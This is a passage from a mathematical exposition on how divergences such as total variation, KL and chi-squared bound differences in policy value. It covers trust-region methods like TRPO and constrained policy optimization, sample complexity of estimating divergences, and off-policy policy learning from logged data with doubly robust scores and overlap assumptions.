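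Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use the covariance itself, without bounding it, to predict how much reward optimal training would gain at a given penalty λ. They need samples only from the untrained model. Their estimates usually converged with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, though more slowly for small λ.

We can compare the bounds using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reference policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for the reference and n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. Mroueh gives upper bounds on the divergences of best-of-n from its reference, and these hold with equality here, so KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n and chi-squared is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The variance of the reference reward and σ² are both 1/12.

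| | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True gain in reward | 0.300 | 0.490 |
| Total variation bound | 0.472 | 0.945 |
| Pinsker bound | 0.564 | 1.344 |
| Sub-Gaussian KL bound | 0.326 | 0.776 |
| Simple Hellinger bound | 0.632 | 1.266 |
| Chi-squared bound | 0.327 | 2.026 |

At n = 4, the two bounds that use the spread of the reward are within 10% of the true gain. At n = 100, chi-squared gives the loosest bound, because best-of-n makes the very best answers almost 100 times as likely and chi-squared squares that ratio. No bound at n = 100 improves on the obvious limit that a policy scoring 0.5 on average can gain at most 0.5.

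### Equal rewards do not imply similar policies

These inequalities guarantee a small difference in value when a divergence is small, but any of the divergences can be large even when the difference in value is small. In the four-answer example, π2 differs from π1 mostly in the length of its answers, π3 makes more mistakes than π1, and π4 gives some harmful answers. The table gives each policy's distance from π1, with π1 as the second distribution.

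| | π2 | π3 | π4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value distance | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | 2.46 | 0.84 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 15.3 | 4.3 | infinite |

π2 and π4 both have exactly the same value as π1. One is at a TV of 0.85 and the other at an infinite KL, so no function of the value distance could serve as an upper limit on either divergence. The two divergences also disagree about which policy is farther away. π4 is the nearest policy by TV, since only 5% of its answers have changed, and the farthest by KL, since π1 never gives harmful answers.

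The bounds work well for π3. It moves probability only from correct answers to wrong ones, so the TV bound is exact. The chi-squared bound is nearly exact. The variance of the reward under π1 is 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0475, so the bound is √(4.275 · 0.0475) ≈ 0.451. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound of 0.65.

### When the divergence is large

When the reward lies between 0 and 1, two policies' values can differ by at most 1, so a bound of 1 or more adds no information. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1 when the KL is 2 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). This is a small KL for a language model, because KL adds up over the tokens of an answer. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens, which gives a Pinsker bound of √5, or about 2.24.

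The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^{−KL}), gives a bound that stays below 1 for any finite KL. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* notes, it is tighter than Pinsker's inequality when KL exceeds about 1.6 nats. But at 10 nats the bound is 0.99998, which in practice is hardly better than the trivial bound of 1.

No other inequality could bound TV much more tightly from KL alone, because a KL of 10 nats is compatible with nearly any TV. A policy that only gives answers from a set with total probability e^{−10}, or about 1 in 22,000, under the reference has a KL of 10 and a TV of almost 1. A policy that copies the reference 99% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer with probability e^{−1000} under the reference, also has a KL of about 10, but its TV is 0.01.

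The bounds can be loose even when the KL divergence is small. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on training language models with delayed feedback, bounds TV by the smaller of Pinsker's bound and a slightly weaker form of Bretagnolle–Huber. In its simulations, the true TV never exceeded this combined bound, but at small KL the bound was about ten times the true TV.

The sub-Gaussian bound is more informative at 10 nats, where it limits the gap to 4.5σ. If the reference policy's rewards roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the value can change by at most about 0.22. So how much a divergence of 10 nats can change the value depends on how widely the reference policy's rewards vary.

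### Many steps: the performance difference lemma

With many steps, the same bounds apply to the policies' occupancy measures, since value is still an average of the reward under them. In this part, J is the discounted total reward without the factor (1 − γ), so we multiply every bound on the average reward per step by 1/(1 − γ). We do not know the occupancy measure of a policy that nobody has run, but we can compute how differently two policies act in a given state.

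Three functions connect these distances to reward. V_π(s) is the expected total reward from following policy π from state s onwards. Q_π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage, A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), is the expected gain or loss from taking a once in s instead of an action drawn from π. The average advantage over π's actions is zero in every state.

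The performance difference lemma expresses the gap between two policies through these advantages:

J(π') − J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · A_π(s_t, a_t) ], where π' generates the states and actions.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) credits this identity to Kakade and Langford (2002) and gives a short proof. A_π(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t). In the discounted sum, the V_π terms cancel from step to step, as in potential shaping, leaving the discounted rewards that π' earns minus V_π at the starting state. The expected value of this difference is J(π') − J(π).

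For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it takes along a narrow mountain path, and γ is 0.99. Policy π never leaves the path, so its value is 100. Policy π' does the same, except that at each step it has a 1% chance of stepping off the edge. Stepping off earns nothing then or later, so its advantage is −100, and the expected advantage of π' in each state on the path is −1. π' spends an expected 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.99) = 50.25 discounted steps on the path. By the lemma, its value is therefore 50.25 lower than that of π, or 49.75, although the TV between the two policies is only 0.01 in each state on the path.

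The general bound follows in two steps. Let α be the largest TV between the two policies' action distributions in any state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Q_π then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the TV bound limits the expected advantage of π' in any state to α/(1 − γ). The lemma adds these up over a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) steps:

|J(π') − J(π)| ≤ α/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the opportunities to deviate, and the other is the most reward that a single deviation can lose. At γ = 0.99 their product is 10,000. On the mountain path, the true loss can nearly reach the bound. If the robot steps off with probability 0.0001 instead, the bound is 1 and the true loss is 0.99.

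The loss can also be much smaller. Suppose the robot loses one step's reward when it leaves the path but is back on it at the next step. Stepping off then has advantage −1, and a 1% chance of it reduces the total reward by 1 instead of 50. The losses differ because of what the environment does after a mistake, but the policies' action probabilities are the same in both versions, so the per-state TV and KL are also the same.

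### Trust regions

The lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, which is awkward for a training method whose data come from the old policy. Schulman and colleagues replace it with a surrogate, which averages the new policy's advantages over the old policy's states:

L_π(π') = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_π(s, a) ], with s from the states π visits and a from π'(·|s).

They then limit the error this causes. Let A_max be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Their bound is

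J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − 4γ · A_max · α² / (1 − γ)².

The proof runs the two policies side by side with the same random numbers, arranged so that in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states and the surrogate has no error. The probability that they have disagreed by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. After that they may be in different states, but the expected advantage of π' in any state is at most 2α · A_max, so the error at step t is at most 4α · A_max · (1 − (1 − α)^t). Summing these errors with discounting gives the penalty, which contains α² because an error requires two disagreements, one to reach a different state and another to act differently there.

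Since TV² ≤ KL, the bound also holds with the largest per-state KL in place of α². A method that maximises this lower bound at every update never makes the policy worse, because keeping the current policy always gives a change of zero.

At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 39,600 · A_max · α². The surrogate gain is at most 200 · A_max · α, because the discount weights sum to 100 and the expected advantage at each step is at most 2α · A_max. The penalty exceeds this maximum gain once α is above about 0.005, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement from any update that moves more than about 0.5% of the action probability in some state.

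Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following the theory would make the steps very small. Their practical method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL between the old and new policies. In experiments with simulated robots, they set the limit to 0.01 and the discount to 0.99. A KL of 0.01 allows a TV of up to 0.07, fourteen times the largest change for which the bound could guarantee any improvement. The method still tended to improve steadily. The bound gives a reason to limit the change, but it does not guarantee that TRPO's steps will improve the policy.

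One weakness is that α is a maximum over states, while TRPO limits an average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, close this gap. Write B for the largest absolute value, over states, of the new policy's expected advantage. Then

J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − 2γ · B / (1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)],

where TV(s) is the total variation between the two policies' action distributions in state s, and the average is over the states that the old policy visits. To prove it, they start from the performance difference lemma and swap the new policy's distribution over states, d', for the old one, d. The swap costs at most B/(1 − γ) times Σ|d' − d|. They then show that

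Σ |d'(s) − d(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[TV(s)],

because a different choice of actions moves at most 2 · TV(s) of probability to other next states, and the effects of that move last for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

B is never more than 2α · A_max, and the average TV is never more than α, so this bound is at least as tight as the earlier one and can be much tighter. For example, if an update changes the policy by a TV of 0.1 in states that make up 1% of the old policy's visits, and doesn't change it elsewhere, then at γ = 0.99 the earlier penalty is 396 · A_max and the new one is at most 4 · A_max.

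Both bounds are loose in the mountain path example. The surrogate predicts a value of 0 for the policy that steps off with probability 0.01, because it is calculated as if the robot were always on the path and could fall repeatedly. The true value is 49.75. The first bound allows an error of 396 and the second allows 198.

Pinsker's inequality turns the average TV into KL: since the square root is a concave function, the average TV is at most √(average KL / 2). If an update maximises the surrogate subject to an average KL of at most δ, the surrogate cannot fall, and Achiam and colleagues conclude that the value drops by at most

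√(2δ) · γ · B / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400 · B. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if B is below about 0.07.

Unlike a value distance, TV and KL do not depend on the reward, so a single limit on them also limits the change in every other quantity that the policy affects, with a separate B for each quantity. Achiam and colleagues use this to train simulated robots to move fast while keeping a separate safety cost under a set level. A method that only kept the old and new policies close in reward would not control the safety cost.

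The same bound still motivates methods for training language models, among them *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026). The second uses KL in the opposite order from TRPO, which is valid because TV is symmetric. The bound's penalty for visiting different states arises only when each token is an action. If a whole answer is one action, γ is 0, the penalty disappears and the surrogate equals the true value, because the policy can't influence which prompts arrive. Limiting the change in policy may still reduce sampling error, because developers have to estimate the surrogate from the old policy's answers.

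### Total variation and reward classes

A reward-class distance lies between the value distance for one reward and total variation (TV). *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) compares it with TV in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. The rewards are weighted sums of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and the distance between policies is the largest TV in any state.

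Renard and colleagues prove that if a sequence of policies converges to the expert in TV, it also converges in the reward-class distance. If the largest TV is α and no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, the reward-class distance is at most 2α/(1 − γ)². This is twice the bound from the mountain path because rewards now range from −1 to 1. Renard and colleagues state the result as "ε-close" in TV implying "ε-close" in the reward-class distance, which leaves out the factor 2/(1 − γ)², equal to 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

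A small reward-class distance does not imply a small TV. The paper's counterexample has one state and two actions. The only feature equals 1 for both actions, so every reward function in the class gives both actions the same reward. The expert picks each action half the time, and the other policy always picks the second. The reward-class distance between the two policies is 0, but their TV is 1/2.

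Ordinary reward classes have the same problem as this very limited one. In the four-answer example, rewards based on correctness and length put π4 at distance 0 from π1, even though π4 gives harmful answers. If the class instead contains every reward between −1 and 1, convergence in the reward-class distance implies that the occupancy measures converge, and therefore that the policies converge in every state the expert visits.

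Changing the definition of value restores the converse in another way. Renard and colleagues add a bonus of τ times the entropy of the policy's action distribution at each step, where entropy measures how random the choice is. The best policy π* is then unique, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly

τ/(1 − γ) · E[ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)) ], with s from the states π visits.

In the counterexample, the even split is now the only optimal policy, and always picking the second action falls short of it by τ · ln 2 per step. With this bonus, a small enough shortfall in value does imply a small KL, and by Pinsker's inequality a small TV, in states the policy visits often. How small the shortfall must be depends on τ. If τ is 0.01, a policy that falls short by 0.01 per step can still have a KL of one nat from the optimal policy.

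## How do these distances enter guarantees for judging and choosing policies from data?

To compute the distances above exactly, we have to know the policies' probabilities and, for the reward-based distances, the reward of every action. Usually we have only a sample of what the policies did. The sample size we need depends on which distance we want to estimate and what else we know.

### Comparing two fixed policies

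Suppose we run each of two policies m times and give every run a reward between 0 and 1. Runs with rewards are called labelled rollouts. The average rewards Ĵ and Ĵ' estimate the two policies' values, and |Ĵ − Ĵ'| estimates the value distance.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error and can be proved as follows. Let Z be one rollout's reward minus its expected value. A reward between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so the mean of e^{λZ} is at most e^{λ²/8} for every λ. The rollouts are independent, so the mean of e^{λ·sum}, where the sum is over m rollouts, is at most e^{mλ²/8}. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level c > 0 with probability at most μ/c. Taking e^{λ·sum} as the quantity and c = e^{λmt}, with λ > 0, bounds the probability that the sum reaches mt by e^{mλ²/8 − λmt}. This bound is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^{−2mt²}.

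Errors can go in either direction and affect either policy, so the chance that one of the averages is off by more than t is at most 4e^{−2mt²}. If neither is, the estimated distance is off by at most 2t. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error in the value distance ≤ √(2 · ln(4/δ) / m).

With 2,000 rollouts per policy and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.066. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 88,000 rollouts per policy. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference Ĵ − Ĵ' lowers the bound for 2,000 rollouts to 0.043.

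The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of possible actions. The same 2,000 rollouts are enough for a policy that chooses between two drugs and for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens.

We can often get a smaller error by running both policies on the same contexts. Suppose each policy picks a single action per context and rewards have no randomness. The mean square of the difference in reward is then D_r², the square of the per-context reward distance. If we know that D_r is at most 0.1, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives an error of about 0.007 with 2,000 contexts.

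The argument extends to a finite class of K rewards if we can score every rollout with each of them. By a union bound over the rewards, the error is at most √(2 · ln(4K/δ) / m) for all K value distances at once. The reward-class distance is the largest of these, so the same bound applies to its estimate. With 2,000 rollouts per policy, the bound is 0.11 for a thousand rewards and 0.13 for a million.

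### Estimating distances between distributions

Total variation is the largest value distance over rewards that equal 1 on some set of outcomes and 0 elsewhere. With S possible outcomes, there are 2^S such rewards, so ln K = S · ln 2 in the formula for a finite class, and the number of samples it gives grows in proportion to S.

Computing TV directly from observed frequencies tends to overestimate it, because chance differences in frequency can't cancel once we take absolute values. For example, if two identical policies each choose uniformly at random among 10,000 outcomes, 100,000 samples from each give an estimated TV of about 0.18 instead of 0.

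Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) showed in *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* how much a better method can reduce this problem. With S possible outcomes and n samples from each distribution, the frequency method's worst-case error is of order √(S/n). Their method still uses the frequencies for outcomes where p and q clearly differ. Where p and q may be equal, it replaces |p − q|, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a polynomial that can be estimated from the sample without bias. This lowers the worst-case error to order √(S/(n · ln n)), and they prove that no method can improve on that order. The number of samples still has to exceed S/ln S, which is infeasible for a language model's 10^94 possible answers unless we know more about the two distributions.

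TV is even harder to estimate when outcomes are continuous. Jiao and colleagues cite a result implying that, for any method and any sample size, some pair of distributions makes the average error in TV almost 1/2, which is about the same as the worst-case error from always answering 1/2.

KL divergence can be hard to estimate from samples even when there are only two outcomes. Let P be a fair coin and let Q land tails with probability e^{−1000} or e^{−2000}. The KL divergence from P to Q is about 499 in the first case and 999 in the second, but no realistic sample from Q will contain any tails, so the data can't distinguish the two cases. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator converges to the true KL for every pair of distributions. Estimation becomes possible if we know that p/q, the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under P and Q, never exceeds u. *Minimax Rate-Optimal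 Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that, with S possible outcomes, this takes more than about S/ln S samples from P and S · u/ln S from Q.

All this changes if we can look up the probability that each policy gives to an outcome. Total variation is the sum of p − q over outcomes where p is larger. Taking out a factor of p turns this into an average over samples from P:

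TV(P, Q) = E_P[ max(0, 1 − q/p) ].

The quantity in brackets is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 2,000 samples from P and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.03, however many outcomes there are. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses this approach for any bounded function of an outcome and its probability. It also proves that the dependence on the error ε cannot be improved. Estimating TV takes on the order of 1/ε² samples and lookups, according to the summary of this result in *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020).

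When we know the probabilities, TV is no harder to estimate than a value distance, and it doesn't need reward labels. A developer comparing two versions of a language model can compute these probabilities, since the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. In a process with many steps, we can also estimate TV over whole paths. We may not know the environment's transition probabilities, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of path probabilities, q/p.

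With KL, known probabilities help less, because ln(p/q) has no upper limit. Suppose the earlier policy, which copies its reference except on an answer with probability e^{−1000} under the reference, gives that answer 0.1% of the time. The KL is then about 1, but 2,000 samples have a 14% chance of missing the answer, which makes the estimate about 0. Canonne and Rubinfeld find a milder version of this problem with entropy, which also averages a logarithm. Even with known probabilities, the number of samples needed to estimate entropy must grow with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

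The table gives the approximate number of samples needed for an error of ε, ignoring constants and the dependence on δ. B is an upper bound on the absolute value of ln(p/q), and u is an upper bound on p/q.

| Distance | Samples only | Samples and known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Value distance (with reward labels) | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Largest gap over K rewards (with labels) | ln K/ε² | ln K/ε² |
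| Total variation | S/(ε² · ln S) | 1/ε² |
| Squared Hellinger | grows with S | 1/ε² |
| KL divergence | impossible in general; more than S · u/ln S if p/q ≤ u | B²/ε² |
| Chi-squared | impossible in general | u²/ε² |

Squared Hellinger distance is as easy to estimate as TV when we know the probabilities p and q that the two policies assign to each sample. If half the samples come from each policy, the distance is the average of 2(√p − √q)²/(p + q), which lies between 0 and 2.

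We cannot look up a human expert's probabilities. We could estimate them first, but that also becomes harder as the number of outcomes grows. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound of order (S + ln(1/δ))/n on the KL error of a distribution estimated from n samples, where S is the number of outcomes and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Using the observed frequencies as the estimate can be far worse, because any possible outcome missing from the sample gets probability zero, which makes the KL infinite.

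### Choosing a policy from logged data

Rollouts require us to run each policy, which we cannot do when there are thousands of candidates or when trying one on patients would be unethical. We may instead have a log of past decisions, in which record i contains a context X_i, the action A_i taken, and the resulting reward Y_i. The log does not include the rewards that other actions would have produced.

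One remedy is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity e_a(x) is the probability that the logging policy took action a in context x. To evaluate a policy π that picks one action per context, we keep the records where A_i = π(X_i), divide each reward by the propensity of the logged action, and average over all n records, counting the dropped ones as zero. An action with propensity 0.1 appears in about a tenth of the records for its context, so dividing its rewards by 0.1 makes up for the records where the logging policy took a different action.

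Chi-squared divergence determines how noisy this estimate can be. Each record's weight is π's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. The weight has mean 1 and variance χ²(π‖e), the chi-squared divergence of π from the logging policy e. With n records and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error is therefore at most √((1 + χ²)/n). If π always picks actions that the logging policy picks with probability 0.01, then 1 + χ² is 100, and the same guarantee may require 100 times as many logged records as fresh rollouts of π.

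Zhou and colleagues use a less noisy estimate, built from the scores in their version of the per-context distance. They predict the reward of each action from the context, and write μ_a(x) for the prediction. The score of action a in record i is

Γ_i(a) = μ_a(X_i) + 1{A_i = a} · (Y_i − μ_a(X_i)) / e_a(X_i).

The second term uses the logged reward to correct the prediction. The scores are correct on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, a property called double robustness. When both are slightly wrong, the error this adds is roughly the product of their errors. With 10,000 records, predictions and propensities that are each off by less than 0.1 add an error of less than 0.01, which is about the size of the sampling error. To keep a record's own noise out of its score, Zhou and colleagues split the log into parts and fit the predictions and propensities for each part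 on the other parts.

The learner then picks the policy π̂ with the highest average score. To see how good it is, let π* be the best policy in the class. By definition, π̂ has at least as high an estimated value as π*. If π* is nevertheless better, the estimated difference between the two policies must be wrong by at least the regret. So

regret of π̂ ≤ the largest error in the estimated difference in value between any two policies in the class.

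The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which may be one whose estimate is too high by chance. The estimated differences in value therefore need to be accurate for all pairs of policies at once, not only for each pair on its own.

### Covering numbers, Rademacher complexity and chaining

For a class of N policies, we could repeat the argument for a finite class of rewards, which introduces a factor of about √(ln N). But most useful classes are infinite. For example, the class of rules "give drug A to everyone above age b, and drug B to everyone else" has one rule for every number b.

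Many of these rules are almost the same. With 100 patients of different ages, every age rule is within Hamming distance 0.1 of one of the five rules that give A to the oldest 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 patients, which means the two rules disagree about at most 10% of patients. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of policies needed to have one within distance ε of every policy in the class. Zhou and colleagues take the largest covering number over all possible lists of contexts, including lists with repeats, and write it N_H(ε). For the age rules, N_H(ε) is never more than 1/ε, rounded up.

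We still have to connect a cover to the errors in the estimated differences. Rademacher complexity makes this easier by replacing the unknown errors with coin flips. Flip a fair coin for each record and let Z_i be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For two policies π_a and π_b, let g_i be the difference between the scores of their chosen actions in record i. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of

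the largest |Z_1 · g_1 + … + Z_n · g_n| / n over all pairs of policies.

The complexity measures how well some pair of policies in the class can match random coin flips. With 2,000 records, a single pair whose scores differ by 1 in every record has a complexity of about 0.018. If the class contains every possible policy, some pair will match every coin flip, and the complexity is 1 no matter how many records there are.

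The expected largest error is at most twice this complexity. To prove this, we compare the log with a second one of the same length. The expected largest error is at most the expected largest gap between the estimates from the two logs. Swapping the i-th records of the two logs changes the sign of their contribution to that gap, but it doesn't change any probabilities because both records come from the same distribution. We can therefore decide each swap by flipping a coin.

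A random sum of ±g_i has a typical size of √(g_1² + … + g_n²). Apart from scaling, this is the reward distance between the two policies, so policies that are close in reward distance have nearly the same random sum, even if they often choose different actions. We could therefore cover the class in reward distance and take the largest sum over the cover. A finer cover reduces the error between each policy and its nearest representative, but it contains more policies. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier bound by Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) uses a single covering number at scale 1/n. This adds a factor of at least √(ln n), even with only two actions.

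Chaining removes this factor by using many scales at once. We start with one policy for the whole class, then move to the nearest policy in a cover at scale 1/2, then in one at scale 1/4, and so on until we are close to the policy we want. The number of possible moves grows at each step, but the moves get shorter. For the age rules there are at most 4^j representatives at scale 2^{−j}, and step j contributes in proportion to 2^{−j} · √(ln 4^j). These contributions (0.59, 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, and so on) add up to about 1.6, even though the class is infinite.

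In general, the sum is close to an integral, which Zhou and colleagues call the entropy integral:

κ(Π) = ∫ √(ln N_H(ε²)) dε, for ε from 0 to 1.

For the age rules, κ is at most about 1.4. More generally, with two actions, κ is at most 2.5 times the square root of the VC dimension, the largest number of contexts on which the policies can produce every possible pattern of choices. For decision trees with three layers, ten features and five actions, Zhou and colleagues' formula bounds κ by about 10.

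### From Hamming distance to a regret bound

The entropy integral uses Hamming covers at scale ε², while chaining needs covers in reward distance at scale ε. The lemma by Zhou and colleagues described earlier connects the two by showing that the covering number in reward distance at ε is at most N_H(ε²). The case of two drugs, A and B, shows where the square comes from. We can make a new list of patients in which each one appears a number of times proportional to the squared difference between the two drugs' scores. On this list, the Hamming distance between two rules is the sum of squared score differences over the patients they treat differently, divided by the sum over all patients. If the class includes both "A for everyone" and "B for everyone", this is the square of the reward distance, whose largest value in the class is 1. A Hamming cover at ε² on the new list is therefore a cover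 at ε in reward distance.

The lemma can fail if no two policies in the class disagree this completely. Consider 1,000 patients with equal score differences and 1,000 rules, each of which gives B to one patient and A to everyone else. Any two rules disagree about exactly two patients, so every pair is at the maximum reward distance of 1, and a cover at ε = 1/2 must contain all 1,000 rules. Yet five rules are enough for a Hamming cover at 1/4 on any list of these patients. The paper's proof fails because its list depends on the two policies, while a cover only has to work for a list fixed in advance. A finer Hamming cover repairs the argument. This makes the complexity term larger, but for classes such as decision trees the regret still shrinks like 1/√n.

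The rest of the proof has four steps:

1. Build the chain for each policy from the finest cover back to the coarsest, so that each policy in a cover leads to only one policy in the next coarser cover. This keeps the number of possible moves small.
2. Show that the moves at the finest scales add an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to the remaining moves and add up their contributions, which produces κ.
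4. Use Talagrand's inequality, which controls the largest of many random sums, to replace the largest squared difference in the sample with the corresponding average over the whole population.

The average in step 4 sets the scale of the final bound. It is the largest mean squared difference in score between two policies in the class:

V* = sup over π_a, π_b in Π of E[ (Γ(π_a(X)) − Γ(π_b(X)))² ].

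Zhou and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for large enough n,

regret ≤ (54.4√2 · κ(Π) + 435.2 + √(2 · ln(1/δ))) · √(V*/n).

Athey and Wager (2017) had already proved such a bound for two actions in *Efficient Policy Learning*, also with estimated propensities. Zhou and colleagues extend it to any finite number of actions. In their account, the scale in the earlier bound is E‖Γ‖², the average sum of the squared scores of all actions, whereas V* includes only the actions on which two policies differ.

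### When policies disagree but little is at stake

Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have a mild form of a disease. Drug A cures 50% of them and drug B cures 52%. The other 10% have a severe form, for which a guideline requires drug A. The candidate policies all follow the guideline and choose the drug for mild patients by a rule based on age. In the logged data, doctors chose each mild patient's drug by coin toss.

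Two of these policies can disagree about 90% of patients, but their expected rewards differ by only 0.02 where they disagree. Their per-context reward distance is therefore at most √(0.9 · 0.02²) ≈ 0.019, a fiftieth of the upper bound that the Hamming distance alone gives.

It would be natural to expect the theorem to give a much smaller regret bound here. If the scores were the exact cure rates, V* would be 0.9 · 0.02² = 0.00036. However, the scores contain actual outcomes, and a patient is either cured or not. The variance of a single outcome is about 0.25, and dividing by the propensity of 0.5 turns this into about 0.5 for each drug. So

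V* ≈ 0.9 · (0.02² + 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.90.

Nearly all of this is noise, which makes the regret bound 50 times as large as it would be with exact cure rates. A small difference in reward tightens the theorem's bound only when the outcomes have little noise, for instance when a fixed program always gives the same answer the same grade.

It does benefit from the policies' agreement about severe cases. Suppose doctors gave B to only 1% of severe patients, and either drug cures half of those who take it. The variance of these patients' scores for B is then about 0.25/0.01 = 25. This variance adds nothing to V*, because no two policies treat these patients differently, but it raises E‖Γ‖² to about 4.

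The constants in the bound are very large. No policy in this class can have a regret above 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.018, and the bound falls below 0.018 only with more than 800 million patients. With V* = 0.00036, it would take about 330,000. Zhou and colleagues note that the constants can be tightened. As it stands, the bound is useful for showing how regret depends on the sample size, the class and the noise, but not for deciding how many patients to enrol.

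The method itself works with far less data. Zhou and colleagues tested it on about 180,000 records from an experiment on voter turnout, in which households received one of four letters or none. The letter that worked best overall revealed people's voting records to their neighbours. A decision tree learned with doubly robust scores did about as well as always sending that letter, while a tree learned with inverse propensity weighting led to turnout 0.4 percentage points lower. When the researchers altered some of the outcomes so that different groups responded best to different letters, the trees beat the best single letter by 2.7 points with doubly robust scores and 2.1 points with inverse propensity weighting.

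Another kind of guarantee does improve when mistakes lose little reward or the best action is clearly better than the others. Suppose the best action in every context is better than the others by at least 0.1. If all our reward estimates are off by less than 0.05, we choose the best action in every context and have no regret. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) extends this idea to continuous actions such as prices or order quantities, which have no such gap because actions close to the best one are almost as good.

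For example, suppose the true value of an action a is −a², so the best action is 0, and our estimate is off by s · a, an error that changes smoothly with the action. We then choose a = s/2 and lose s²/4. If s shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/n. Wang and colleagues prove that rates faster than 1/√n are possible in general when the estimation error is smooth in this way, provided the value does not have too flat a peak in too many states. Zhou and colleagues' bound does not give this faster rate, because it controls the error in every comparison between policies, including comparisons that don't affect which policy the learner picks.

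### The overlap assumption

These guarantees for logged data require every action to have some chance of appearing in the log. Zhou and colleagues assume that there is a number η > 0 such that

e_a(x) ≥ η for every action a and every context x.

This is the overlap assumption. The guarantees also assume that rewards have a limited range and that the context includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and the log doesn't record frailty, the drug will seem worse than it is.

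Without overlap, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose doctors never gave B to severe patients, half of whom recover with A, and no guideline settles which treatment to use. B might cure all of them or none of them, and the log would look the same in both cases, however long it was. The learner's regret could be 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 whichever treatment it chooses, since B might have cured everyone if it chooses A, or might cure nobody if it chooses B.

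Overlap can also disappear gradually. Many systems learn while they collect data and try actions that seem poor less and less often. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, study logs in which every action has a propensity of at least g_t at step t. They prove that in the worst case, the regret of any learning method is at least of order

√(dimension of the class / (g_1 + … + g_T)),

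where the dimension is a version of the VC dimension for several actions. The sum in the denominator is the guaranteed expected number of times that the log contains a given action. If g_t falls like 1/√t, the sum grows like √T and the regret shrinks no faster than T^{−1/4}. For 10,000 records this is 0.1, compared with 0.01 when propensities stay constant. If g_t falls faster than 1/t, for example like 1/t², the sum never exceeds a fixed number, so a good action may appear only a few times however long the log becomes.

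Zhan and colleagues also give a method that matches this lower limit up to logarithmic factors. It weights each record in proportion to g_t, so that late records, whose scores may be very noisy, count less.

The overlap assumption is sometimes stronger than necessary. In *Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources*, Carranza and Athey (2024) point out that a method by Jin and colleagues (2022) needs overlap only for the best policy's actions. This pessimistic method gives a policy a lower score when the log contains little evidence about its actions. In the clinic, it would avoid an untried drug B and could still do nearly as well as any policy whose actions appear often enough in the log. However, the learner has to know the propensities in advance, and medical records rarely include them.

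## What does an imitator gain by matching rewards instead of behaviour?

Recordings of an expert at work are logged data without the rewards. A learner can try to copy everything in the recordings, or only the parts that matter for the reward. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, argued in 2016 that copying everything is inefficient, because we often care about some aspects of a person's behaviour more than others. She proposed scoring an imitator more heavily on the ones we care about more.

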